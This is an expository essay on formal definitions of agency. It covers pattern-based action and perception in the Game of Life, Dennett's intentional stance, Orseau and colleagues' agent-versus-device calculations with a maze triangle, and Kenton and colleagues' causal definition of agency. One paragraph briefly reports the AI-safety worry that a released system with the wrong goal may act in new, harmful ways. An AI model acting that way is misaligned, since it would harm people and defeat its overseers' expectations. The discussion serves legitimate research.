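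The definition can also cover a longer period by requiring the two entities to have the same cells and surroundings for several steps before they diverge. The gliders above would not meet this requirement because they were not in the same cells one step earlier.

"Unpredictable" here means that the alternative history must be possible, but it need not be likely. Suppose an entity does one thing in 999 cases out of 1,000 and something else in the remaining case. An observer who always predicted the usual outcome would rarely be wrong, yet the entity acts in all 1,000 cases.

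The definition also fails to distinguish what someone does from what happens to her, because it counts as an action any event in an entity that its present surroundings leave open. A woman who hiccups has done nothing in the ordinary sense. But if nothing outside her body signalled the hiccup beforehand, another history might have had the same surroundings and no hiccup, and then the hiccup counts as an action. If someone tickles her in her sleep and her arm rises, that counts too, provided that whether it rises depends partly on the state of her nerves. Biehl and Polani say that actions in their sense need no purpose.

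### The link to non-heteronomy

In the perception-action loop, where the agent always occupies the same variables, this condition turns into a formula. Bertschinger and colleagues had proposed a measure of how far an agent's environment fails to determine it:

*H*(*M*ₜ₊₁ | *E*ₜ) = −Σ *p*(*e*) Σ *p*(*m*′ | *e*) log₂ *p*(*m*′ | *e*)

The outer sum runs over present states *e* of the environment, and the inner sum runs over next states *m*′ of the agent. The result is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the agent's next state given the environment's present state. It is zero if the environment's present state determines the agent's next state. If it is greater than zero, the agent is non-heteronomous, meaning that nothing else wholly governs it.

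Biehl and Polani prove that *H*(*M*ₜ₊₁ | *E*ₜ) > 0 exactly when some entity acts at *t*. With *n* possible next states, the value can be as high as log₂ *n*. Non-heteronomy describes the agent's whole range of possible histories, whereas an action belongs to one entity at one time in one history. The definition by patterns also applies to things that move from cell to cell, such as gliders, but nobody has yet worked out a corresponding formula for them.

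Bertschinger and colleagues thought autonomy required both non-heteronomy and that the agent's present state help determine its next one. Biehl and Polani leave the second requirement to the choice of entity-set. That choice must also exclude random events, which would otherwise count as perfect actions under their definition.

### Perceiving as being affected

Perception goes the other way, from the surroundings to the entity. The thermostat's rooms fell into groups according to their effect on its switch, and in the perception-action loop each such group is one perception. For patterns the grouping takes more work, because a pattern has only one future. Biehl and Polani hold the entity's past up to time *t* fixed and collect all the entities that share this past and still exist at *t*+1. They sort these into branches, putting entities with the same next state together. Two possible surroundings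 *u* and *u*′ then amount to the same perception if

*p*(branch | *u*, past) = *p*(branch | *u*′, past)

for every branch. If all surroundings fall into one group, they make no difference to the entity's next state, and it perceives nothing.

This is perception in a very thin sense. It covers every effect that the surroundings have on an entity, so a stone that the sun warms perceives the sun. The one exception is that the entity has to survive, so the classification leaves out surroundings that destroy it. For example, an entity does not perceive a lethal blow, even though the blow has a large effect on it.

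Beer had already analysed the glider in this way in a 2014 study, which Biehl summarises. He considered the possible states of the cells around a glider, optionally leaving out those that destroy it at the next step. For each of the glider's shapes, he grouped these states by what the glider does next. He called the groups for all the shapes together the glider's cognitive domain. The term comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who describe living things as networks of processes that keep producing themselves.

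If we add one live cell two rows above the top cell of glider 1 at time *t*, in the same column, that cell dies at the next step and has no effect on the glider. The empty grid and the grid with the extra cell therefore belong to one group. If we instead put the extra cell two rows below the middle of the glider's bottom row, the next step produces a shape with six live cells. A glider always has five, so the extra cell destroys the glider.

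Biehl is confident that his notion of perception generalises Beer's to universes that involve chance and to other kinds of entity, though he has not proved it. He and Polani define actions differently from Beer, who thought an observer would interpret the sequence of the glider's states as its behaviour. They count a state as an action only if a different state could have occurred in the same surroundings.

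### Agents of one bit

The definitions are easiest to assess in the smallest case, with one agent bit *M* and one environment bit *E*. In this example, *E* never changes, and all four combinations of starting values are equally likely. The table compares four rules for *M*. "XOR" means the next value of *M* is 1 if *M* and *E* differ and 0 if they match.

| Rule for *M* | Uncertainty about next *M*, given *E* | Uncertainty about next *M*, given *M* and *E* | Perceptions |
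|---|---|---|---|
| *M* becomes *M* XOR *E* | 1 bit | 0 | two |
| *M* copies *E* | 0 | 0 | two |
| *M* never changes | 1 bit | 0 | none |
| *M* becomes the result of a coin toss | 1 bit | 1 bit | none |

Under the XOR rule, *M* stays the same when *E* is 0 and flips when *E* is 1. Someone who knows only *E* cannot tell what *M* will be next, so *M* acts. *M* also has two perceptions, because the value of *E* affects the next *M*. If *M* copies *E*, it still has two perceptions, but it has no actions, because anyone who knows *E* also knows the next *M*. A bit that never changes perceives nothing, but it still acts at every step, because someone who knows only *E* cannot tell whether *M* is always 0 or always 1.

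Action therefore does not require randomness in the rule. The XOR bit and the unchanging bit both follow deterministic rules, and both have the full bit of uncertainty. But action does require several possible histories. Suppose the XOR rule stays the same but *M* always starts at 0. After one step *M* equals *E*, after two it is 0 again, and so on, so someone who knows *E* and the time can always work out the next *M*. The mechanism is unchanged, but there are no longer any actions. A universe with a deterministic rule and only one possible starting state has only one history, so it contains no actions.

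Biehl argues that histories that never happen matter to anything in the environment that tries to model its world. The modeler's data fit both continuations, so it has to prepare for both. This explains why an observer would use alternative histories. The definition does not depend on whether those histories are real alternatives for the entity.

The unchanging bit is a more serious problem. It is the simplest possible memory, and if it acts, so does a mark on a sheet of paper in a closed drawer. Whether it acts also depends on what its surroundings contain. Suppose that *E* copies *M* instead of keeping its own value. *M* acts at the first step, since *E* starts out unrelated to it. From then on *E* holds a record of *M*, and *M* never acts again, although it continues exactly as before. By the same reasoning, a woman would stop acting if a device outside her body kept a complete, current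 record of everything in her that affects her next movement. Biehl might accept that, given his remark about the apple. Most people would say that she still raises her arm and that the device has only made her predictable.

The thermostat gives a similarly odd result. With its single threshold of 20 degrees, it perceives but does not act, like the bit that copies *E*. Real thermostats usually have a margin, so the switch might go on below 19 degrees, go off above 21 and stay as it is in between. In a room at 20 degrees, the switch's next position then depends on its present one, so it acts, unless its present position can be inferred from the warmth of the radiator. The margin is there to stop the heating from going on and off too often, and it hardly seems to be what separates agents from other things.

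Requiring agents to perceive as well as act excludes the unchanging bit, but not a slightly modified version. Let *M* keep its value when *E* is 0 and become 0 when *E* is 1, like a mark that someone can erase. The next *M* is uncertain when *E* is 0 but not when *E* is 1, so the average uncertainty at the start is half a bit and *M* acts. If *M* is 1, the value of *E* also makes a difference to it, so it has two perceptions. The erasable mark therefore meets both conditions, and either the choice of entity-set or a requirement about goals will have to exclude it.

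### Which patterns count as entities

The largest possible entity-set contains every pattern. Philosophers call the corresponding view of ordinary objects unrestricted composition, the view that any things together make up a further thing. Biehl finds this implausible because half a glider and half of a distant block of cells are less of a unit than a whole glider is. Likewise, a monkey's leg belongs with the rest of the monkey and not with part of a nearby tree trunk.

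Some existing methods highlight gliders and similar structures by evaluating the grid one step at a time. When two gliders collide and one comes out, these methods don't determine whether it is one of the originals or a new glider, because they don't connect the structures at one step with those at the next. An entity-set settles such cases because it is based on evaluating each structure's whole history.

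Beer uses organisational closure as the criterion for a whole career. According to Biehl's account of a companion study, Beer sorted the ways a cell's neighbourhood determines its next state into five kinds of process. He then traced how cell states take part in processes and how processes produce new states. If the same network of relations recurs later, the organisation is closed, and the entity's boundary consists of whatever the recurrence depends on. By this criterion, the glider includes a surrounding layer of dead cells as well as its five live ones.

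Under this criterion, an entity that loses closure even for a moment has ceased to exist, even if closure is then recovered. Beer considered requiring only the potential for closure, but then a series of disturbances could take an entity further and further from the organisation that was supposed to define it. He also considered accepting any kind of closure, but then a blinker (a row of three live cells that keeps turning between horizontal and vertical) could become a glider and still be the same entity. He did not settle on a general definition.

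Biehl's own criterion, that every part of an entity should make the rest more probable, has an exact form. For a pattern *x*, he considers every way of dividing it into two or more parts and compares the probability of the whole with the probability it would have if the parts were independent:

*ι*(*x*) = min log₂ [ *p*(*x*) / (*p*(part 1) × *p*(part 2) × …) ]

The minimum is over all divisions. If *ι*(*x*) is greater than zero, no division leaves the parts independent of one another, and the pattern is an entity. Biehl calls this complete local integration.

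For the unchanging bit *M*, the pattern "*M* is 0 at the first step and 0 at the second" has probability 1/2, because *M* starts at 0 half the time and then stays there. Each part on its own also has probability 1/2, so the pattern would have probability 1/4 if the parts were independent. The ratio of 1/2 to 1/4 is 2, so *ι* is 1 bit. Two unrelated things don't make one entity, so *ι* should not be above zero for a pattern that combines two independent unchanging bits. It isn't, because the ratio is 1 when we divide the pattern between the bits.

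The measure, though, accepts the unchanging bit, which we wanted to exclude, and rejects the first two steps of the XOR bit, the only bit in the table that both acts and perceives. If we ignore *E*, the XOR bit's values at those two steps are independent. Each combination has probability 1/4, so *ι* is 0 and the pattern is not an entity. To get an entity, we have to add the first value of *E* to the pattern, which brings part of the environment inside the agent.

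Integration excludes the coin toss, because its results are independent of one another. Biehl hoped it would exclude random actions in general, but his own calculations cast doubt on this. He examined two bits over three steps. At each step, both bits keep their values with probability 97 per cent and otherwise jump to one of the three other combinations, each with probability 1 per cent. The most strongly integrated patterns consist of one bit staying the same. But some weakly integrated patterns span both bits, and one of them performs an action that is purely random. The entire universe, including the entity, is in the same state at *t* in both histories, and only chance makes them differ afterwards.

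Biehl lists several possible explanations. The definition of action may be too weak, and should require the entity's present state to influence its next one. The measure of integration may also be too weak, though he would find that surprising. The noise might be connected to the rest of the pattern in a way visible only over the whole history. Or random "actions" might be harmless, because an entity that performs them could never be pursuing a goal. He finds none of these satisfactory. The first raises a further problem, because if actions themselves connect each step to the next, it is unclear why we need to identify entities first.

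Another oddity is that some integrated patterns skip a step, so that the entity exists at the first and third steps but not at the second. Integrated patterns can also overlap, which causes a problem for perception. Two entities with the same past may occur together in one history and then differ, so they are not alternative futures and their probabilities don't add up properly. Considering only some of the entities avoids this, but different selections can yield different perceptions. Forbidding overlaps would also solve the problem, but a person and one of her cells overlap, and both might be entities.

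The measure also can't be applied to a system of realistic size, because there are too many ways to divide up the variables. Six variables, as in Biehl's examples, can be divided up in 203 ways, and ten variables in 115,975. Following a glider through five steps in a grid of sixteen cells would involve eighty variables, which can be divided up in more ways than any computer could check. So it is still unknown whether the glider, the example that motivated the approach, is an entity by this measure.

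### From patterns to interpretations

If inert memory counts as integrated, a definition of goals has to exclude it. Biehl expects goals to connect an entity's perceptions with its actions, so that its actions suit what affects it. He does not define goals, and he and Polani are unsure whether this connection would rule out even random events, because a random number generator can help achieve a goal.

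Later work by Biehl, Nathaniel Virgo and others approaches goals through beliefs. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) sets out when we can consistently treat the states of a physical system as beliefs. An interpretation map assigns each state a set of probabilities for something the system does not observe directly. If an input moves the system from one state to another, the beliefs assigned to the new state must follow from the old beliefs and the input by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

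Suppose a counter goes up by one whenever someone draws a red ball from an urn and down by one for a blue ball, with the ball put back each time. We can interpret the count *n* as a belief about whether two thirds of the balls are red or two thirds are blue, with odds of 2ⁿ to 1 in favour of red. Another red ball should double the odds, and the counter moves to *n*+1. If the counter reset to zero after every third ball, this interpretation would fail, because the counter would discard evidence that still bears on the question. The mechanism therefore rules out some interpretations, but it doesn't single out one. We could equally well interpret the ordinary counter as a belief about whether three quarters of the balls are red or three quarters are blue, with odds of 3ⁿ to 1.

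The 2021 paper accepts this consequence and says that the system's dynamics cannot determine which interpretation is correct. Whether an interpretation is consistent also depends only on the system's internal workings, so the counter would qualify even if there were no urn and a faulty wire produced the inputs. This differs considerably from the earlier definitions, in which an entity's actions depended on what its surroundings could reveal.

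*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals and actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem of choosing actions to gain reward with only partial information about the state of the world. A system counts as solving a POMDP if we can consistently interpret its states as beliefs about the hidden state of the world, and its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs. Uncertainty about its next state is therefore no longer enough for erasable paper to qualify. But the definition excludes little unless the rewards are restricted. If the reward is the same whatever happens, every action is equally good, and even a bit that never changes solves the problem, provided we interpret its inputs as irrelevant to its beliefs.

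For Biehl and Virgo, an agent is a system together with an interpretation of this kind. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) continues the approach and attributes the choice of interpretation map to the observer, not the system. In the earlier work, the transition rule, the possible starting states and the entity-set together determined what acted, and Biehl had hoped to derive the entity-set from the other two.

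## Agency as the best description of behaviour

If an agent is a system together with an interpretation, as Biehl and Virgo propose, many things could be agents, because a patient observer can usually find some interpretation that fits. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to choose among interpretations, which is to credit a system with beliefs and goals when doing so lets us predict what it will do. In his view, having beliefs and goals is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

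### Three ways to predict

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, an observer uses the system's materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do, as we do when we set an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

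The intentional stance is often the only practical one for someone playing chess against a computer. Nobody can trace the currents in its circuits during a game, but any competent player can predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing. The rules usually allow many moves, of which only about half a dozen are any good, so the player can rule out most of them even when she can't predict the exact move.

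A stone is at the other extreme. Newton's laws directly give the path of a thrown stone. If we said instead that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path, as *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) points out. The thermostat lies between the two. "If the temperature is below the target, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the target" are about equally simple, so neither description has a clear advantage.

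On Dennett's account, the intentional stance does not make everything an agent. We can predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett still excludes the lectern, because we already knew that it would stay put and invented the beliefs to match, so the stance told us nothing new.

This reply raises another worry, which Dennett takes from Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians arrive who are such good physicists that they can predict every movement on Wall Street from the positions of particles. They don't need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat. It seems to follow that we are believers only to less clever observers. Dennett answers that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.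 The Martians can predict the exact finger movements and sounds with which a broker orders 500 shares in General Motors. But if they don't realise that countless other movements and sounds would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real feature of the world.

One contributor to *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?* draws a weaker conclusion from the same idea. He holds that there is no fact about whether something is an agent, only a fact about whether treating it as one helps us predict it. In 1981 Dennett made the stronger claim that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by taking the intentional stance.

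### Patterns and compression

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what makes such a pattern real, starting with pictures made of 900 dots. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black with ten white, so that five black squares appear. It then adds random errors, more in some pictures than in others. A sender can specify each dot in a picture, which takes 900 bits, or describe the squares and list the wrong dots. If nine dots are wrong, the list takes about 70 bits. If a quarter are wrong, it takes about 730, which still leaves a saving. If half are wrong, the list alone takes 900 bits, so describing the squares saves nothing.

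Dennett argues that a pattern in data is real if there is a description shorter than the full list of data points, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A description can therefore be wrong in places and still capture something real. This matters for beliefs and goals because people forget things and act irrationally, and no account of what they want predicts everything they do.

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of gliders and other shapes can carry out any computation, so one could play chess against itself. By one estimate, such a machine would cover about ten trillion cells if it could also copy itself. An observer could predict its future by applying the rule to every cell over hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who had worked out which shapes stand for which chess moves could instead predict it by working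 out White's best move. This prediction may be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine, but it takes far less work.

However, more than one description may be short enough. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have each worked out what Ella believes and wants. Their accounts agree in outline but differ in detail, so Brown and Jones sometimes make different predictions. For example, one might expect her to order steak and the other lobster. Both are sometimes wrong and attribute their errors to noise. Dennett thinks that if both predict her behaviour equally well over many years, no deeper fact determines which of them has found her real beliefs.

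Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far this account is committed to beliefs being real, and proposes a stricter test. A system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can faithfully translate its physical states into that pattern. In the Game of Life, such a program might list a few dozen shapes and the chess symbols they stand for. If the program had to be as long as the record of the chess game, the chess pattern would come from the program rather than from the cells.

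### Comparing devices with agents

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They start with a system, already marked off from its surroundings, that receives an input and returns an output at each step. A device description maps the inputs and the system's history directly to outputs or their probabilities. An agent description names a goal and supposes that the system chooses outputs that serve that goal. They then calculate which kind of description better accounts for the recorded outputs.

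Since the observer doesn't know which device or which goal to consider, she averages over many. Write *x* for all the inputs and *y* for all the outputs. Each device description *d* has a weight *w*(*d*), which reflects how plausible it was before she saw any data, and each goal *u* has a weight *w*(*u*). The weights within each group add up to 1. The two averages, or mixtures, are

*D* = Σ *w*(*d*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *d*)

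*G* = Σ *w*(*u*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *u*)

If she begins by thinking an agent and a device equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *G* / (*D* + *G*)

If the recorded outputs are three times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture, the probability that the system is an agent is 3/4.

To calculate *G*, the observer has to know what an agent with a given goal would do. Orseau and colleagues represent a goal as a function that assigns a reward at each step. The value of a move is the reward it is expected to bring at once plus the value of what follows, multiplied by a factor below 1 so that later rewards count for less. A perfectly rational agent always makes a move of the highest value. To allow for mistakes, they suppose that the agent does this with probability 1 − *ε* and does something else with probability *ε*, and they average over every *ε*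 from 0 to 1. If there are four possible moves and exactly one is best at each step, a system that makes *k* best moves in *T* steps gets

*P*(*y* | *x*, *u*) = (1/3)ᵀ⁻ᵏ / [(*T* + 1) × *C*(*T*, *k*)]

Here *C*(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* steps out of *T*. For a system that never makes a mistake, the formula reduces to 1/(*T* + 1).

### A triangle in a maze

Orseau and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze. The system is a triangle that can move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it. The maze contains four fixed balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. Reaching each balloon is a possible goal, and the four goals have equal weight.

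The device descriptions use much less information. A device reacts only to its own last move and to the kind of cell in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 contexts, and since a device could make any of four moves in each, there are about 280 trillion devices that always react in the same way. Orseau and colleagues also allow for devices that react unpredictably. If the triangle has been in a context *n* times and made the four moves *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃ and *n*₄ times there, that context contributes a factor of

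3! × *n*₁! × *n*₂! × *n*₃! × *n*₄! / (*n* + 3)!

and *D* is the product of these factors.

The experimenters sent the triangle along six paths. Their results below are in bits, converted from natural logarithms. A description *b* bits long corresponds to a likelihood of 2⁻ᵇ, so the shorter description is more probable.

| Path | Device description | Agent description | Probability of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
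| In circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | almost 0 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | 0.999 |
| To the blue balloon by a poor route | 120.5 | 103.9 | above 0.999 |
| Straight on, turning at each wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | almost 0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to the green one | 93.0 | 43.7 | above 0.999 |
| At random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | 0.08 |

The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the quickest route takes 36. It still counts as an agent because the balloon is so hard to reach that a device would be even less likely than an agent to take such a path. A simple reflex explains the path that turns at each wall, so we don't need to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

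We can also apply Dennett's test for a real pattern to these figures. Listing moves one at a time takes 2 bits per move, so the 66 steps to the blue balloon would take 132 bits, and both descriptions are shorter than that. For the circles, the list would take 50 bits, so the device description saves almost half and the agent description saves nothing. For the random path, the list would take 200 bits and both descriptions are longer. The formula still gives the device a probability of 0.92 on this path, which has no pattern, because it divides the probability between agent and device without testing whether either description is good.

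For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent mixture that allows goals to change. At step *t*, the agent switches to another goal with probability 1/(*t* + 1). Without this allowance, the agent description would take 132.9 bits, much more than the device description. When the goal doesn't change, the allowance adds less than 7 bits over 100 steps. The calculation also tracks which goal is most probable at each step. From step 3 to step 19, the triangle seemed to be heading for a balloon other than the magenta one. It became clear that it was heading for the green one only after it later passed the entrance to a corridor.

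### Ten steps worked by hand

Suppose the triangle takes ten steps, and each is the single best move towards the red balloon. An agent trying to reach the red balloon would do this with probability 1/11. The red balloon has a weight of 1/4. If the other balloons lie in other directions, their contribution is small enough to ignore, so *G* is about 1/44.

The value of *D* depends on the contexts. In a straight, empty corridor, the triangle always has an empty cell in front of it and has always just made the same move, so all ten steps fall in one context. Then

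*D* = 3! × 10! / 13! = 6 / (11 × 12 × 13) = 1/286

and the probability of agency is 286/330, or about 0.87.

Now suppose the route bends, so that the ten steps fall in five contexts, two in each, and the triangle makes the same move both times in each context. Each context contributes a factor of 3! × 2! / 5! = 1/10, so *D* is 1/100,000. The probability of agency is 100,000/100,044, or about 0.9996.

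The triangle heads for the balloon equally well in both cases, and *G* is the same. But the device description now needs five separate reactions, and on that description it is a coincidence that all five bring the triangle closer to the red balloon. Bennett makes a similar point in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* about an animal that seeks food in many ways, each in response to different stimuli. These movements all get the animal food, but he doubts that a physiologist would find anything else common to them all that other movements lack.

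### Looking up the moves

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous list of sensible conversations. A machine could look up its moves in a maze in the same way. It would behave exactly like an agent but would never compare one move with another. Orseau and colleagues use only inputs and outputs, so they must assign it the same probability of agency as a machine that makes the same moves by planning its route. Simon McGregor, one of those colleagues, has elsewhere called this sort of view "as-if" agency, on which the question is whether a system behaves as if it were an agent.

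Their experiments were already something like this, since the experimenters supplied the triangle's moves. We can also apply the formula to a list of moves. Suppose the triangle contains a list that gives one move for each cell in the maze, and its ten steps take it through ten different cells. If device descriptions can refer to cells, each cell is a context that the triangle visits once, and it contributes 3! × 1! / 4! = 1/4. The likelihood of all ten steps is then about one in a million under the device description, compared with 1/44 under the agent description. The probability of agency is about 0.99996, even though the triangle works by looking up its moves.

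Dennett's criterion commits him to this result, which has some merit. A random list of moves would almost never lead to the red balloon, so a list that does lead there contains a pattern, and the shortest description of that pattern mentions the balloon. A critic may reply that the agent was whoever wrote the list, and that the machine only replays their choices, as a recording replays a voice. But natural selection shaped an ant's inherited routines, and few people would conclude that natural selection is an agent and the ant isn't.

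Dennett also argues that complex behaviour severely limits what can be going on inside a system. He imagines improving a thermostat step by step. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people and an ear for complaints, learns some geography, and buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The original thermostat could also have controlled the water level in a tank, but the more the improved one can do, the fewer other jobs its internal states would suit. A list of responses might avoid this limit, but it would have to be impossibly large. With six kinds of cell, a list covering every sequence of 66 cells that the triangle might see in front of it would need about 2 × 10⁵¹ entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

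Long and flexible behaviour is therefore good reason to think that a system isn't looking everything up. This is evidence about how real systems work, but it doesn't fix the definition, because the list with one move per cell would fit on a page. Anyone who thinks this list lacks something a planner has must add a condition about what happens inside the system.

### Choosing the weights

The probability of 0.87 for the straight corridor is suspicious because the triangle only moved straight ahead, as a puck sliding on ice would. If the corridor were 100 steps long, the probability would rise to 0.998.

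This is because the two mixtures learn at different speeds. After *n* correct moves, the agent description with the right goal gives the next correct move a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The device description starts by treating all four moves as equally likely, so it gives that move a probability of only (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 4). If we instead assume that a device has one preferred move in each context and departs from it at some unknown rate, as an agent departs from the best move, then *D* is also 1/44 for the straight corridor and the probability of agency falls to one half. With five contexts, the same change raises *D* to about 1/59,000, but the probability of agency still exceeds 0.999. The result for the bending route is therefore much less sensitive to the weights.

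The result also depends on which goals are on the list. If the triangle headed straight for an unmarked corner, none of the four goals would fit. If the list included "keep away from walls", the path that turns at each wall might be classified as an agent's.

To avoid picking the candidates by hand, Orseau and colleagues consider including every device that a computer program can describe. A program *l* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so simpler devices start out as more plausible. The method comes from Ray Solomonoff. If any program describes the system correctly, the weighted mixture of all the programs soon predicts almost as well as that program.

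It works less well for telling agents from devices. As Orseau and colleagues acknowledge, one of the programs will be an interpreter for agents, which takes a goal and works out the best moves. Any agent can then also be described as a device, though the description is longer by the length of the interpreter. If the interpreter is *c* bits long and the goals have corresponding weights, *D* can never be less than *G*/2ᶜ, so the odds in favour of agency can never exceed 2ᶜ to 1, however long we watch. For an interpreter of ten bits, the limit is 1,024 to 1. A real interpreter would be longer, but its length depends on the programming language, and it could be very short in a language with a built-in command for planning.

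Goals are just as flexible. "Do what this device would do" is a goal, and an agent that pursued it without error would behave exactly like the device. If the list of goals includes every goal of this kind, *G* can't fall far below *D* either. Evidence could then change the probability of agency only within limits that depend on the language. An observer's initial choices could affect her classification indefinitely, even though they would soon stop affecting her predictions.

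Orseau and colleagues suggest using a prior that also penalises programs for taking a long time to run. An interpreter that describes an agent as a device has to plan, which is slow, so this prior would give it less weight. But agent descriptions are not penalised for planning time, because calculating the best moves is part of what makes them agent descriptions. If every device can also be described as an agent, everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose reducing the weight of a goal *l* bits long from 2⁻ˡ to 2⁻²ˡ. This change may produce sensible results, but it is hard to see it as a fact about what agents are.

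They acknowledge this and call their definition relative, since the weights can depend on an observer's background knowledge and computing power. Still, two observers who use the same weights must get the same answer from the same data, and in clear cases quite different starting points lead to the same conclusion. For example, an observer would have had to favour agents beforehand by almost 300 million to one to conclude that the triangle moving in circles was probably an agent.

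### Does a good prediction explain anything?

A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. Someone might say that beliefs and goals also predict behaviour without explaining it, and that the real explanation of what a chess computer does is in its circuits.

Dennett replies that anyone who has found a predictive pattern of this sort has found a cause. Suppose a restaurant puts a sign reading "Free Lunch" in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the size of the crowd more than changing the colour of the letters. Beliefs differ in this respect from barometer readings, because moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't bring on a storm.

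But the reply depends on what happens when we change something, whereas Orseau and colleagues calculate their probabilities from a record of what a system did. If experimenters send a triangle along a fixed path to the magenta balloon, it gets a 0.999 probability of agency, but it would follow the same path if someone moved the balloon. A high probability of agency therefore doesn't show that the balloon's position affected the triangle's moves.

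The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a related problem in response to *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an online essay about Dennett. Many arguments about the dangers of AI suppose that a system will do something new and harmful after its release because it has the wrong goal. If having a goal means only that the intentional stance predicts the system's behaviour, Shah asked, why should the stance keep working in circumstances that nobody has observed? He thought we need other evidence, such as how the system works inside or what its training tends to produce. jbkjr replied that we can also require an interpretation to hold in new circumstances, but that finding one would mean matching the causes of the system's behaviour as closely as possible, which requires assumptions about its internal workings. Shah agreed.

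Dennett partly explains why the stance should keep working. He compares the rules of sensible thought to the principles of aerodynamics, which a bird's wing conforms to although nothing in the wing represents them. Natural selection favoured wings that conformed to those principles, and it would also favour animals that acted sensibly. This gives us some reason to expect an animal to act sensibly in situations like those its ancestors survived, but much less reason in situations unlike those, where its behaviour may depend on details of its nervous system that made no difference before.

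## Agency as adaptation to changed consequences

If experimenters moved the magenta balloon, a triangle heading for it would turn, but a triangle on a fixed path would not. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base their definition of agency on this kind of difference. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule linking what it observes to what it does, if its actions affected the world differently.

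A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense. If its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably charge a different price. Kenton and colleagues contrast the firm with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as any plug, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size.

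The rock also illustrates one of their objections to the method of Orseau and colleagues, which could count a system as an agent when its behaviour suits a goal only by accident. They add that if a system makes only a single two-way choice, its behaviour is too short to compress, so describing it in terms of a goal can't be any shorter. But the system's policy can still change when the consequences of its choice change.

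### Variables and mechanisms

A causal model consists of variables and arrows, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. An experimenter finds the arrows by intervening, that is, by setting a variable from outside instead of waiting for it to take some value. For example, moving a barometer's needle by hand changes the reading but not the weather, so no arrow runs from the reading to the weather.

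Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a second variable, called its mechanism, which specifies how the first responds to its causes. For a thermostat's switch, the ordinary variable is its position, and the mechanism is the rule "on below 20 degrees". Holding the switch on for an evening intervenes on the ordinary variable, while changing the rule's threshold from 20 to 16 degrees intervenes on the mechanism.

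Researchers often assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, altitude affects air temperature by the same physical law in every country, even though altitudes differ. This assumption fails for agents. A firm's rule for setting prices depends on how its customers respond to prices.

The system has to be aware of a change before it can adapt to it, but awareness may not seem to belong in a definition that is supposed to mention only events. Kenton and colleagues make the term more concrete by imagining that the same situation occurs many times. An intervention on a mechanism applies in every round, so the system can learn from the results, while an intervention on an ordinary variable affects only one round, after the policy has settled. Being aware of a change can then simply mean that the system has gone through enough rounds for the change to affect its policy.

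### The mouse on the ice

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Each round, it chooses to go left or right, and this choice is the variable *D*. The floor is icy, so the mouse's position, *X*, matches its choice with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse must choose without seeing it. *U* is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

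A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese by going right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is there instead. Its chance of success is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and choosing left gives it a chance of 0.30. After enough rounds, it will choose right. The experimenter now changes *p* and *q*, each time giving the mouse long enough to learn:

| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | What the mouse learns to do |
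|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | go right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | go left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | go left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | go right |

An algorithm turns such experiments into a graph. It takes two variables at a time, holds all the others fixed, sets one of the pair to different values and checks whether the other changes. The mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. The mechanisms here are *p*, *q* and the mouse's rule for choosing. Changing either *p* or *q* alone changes the rule, so arrows run from both to the rule. Changing the rule doesn't make the floor less slippery or otherwise alter *p* or *q*, so no arrows run back.

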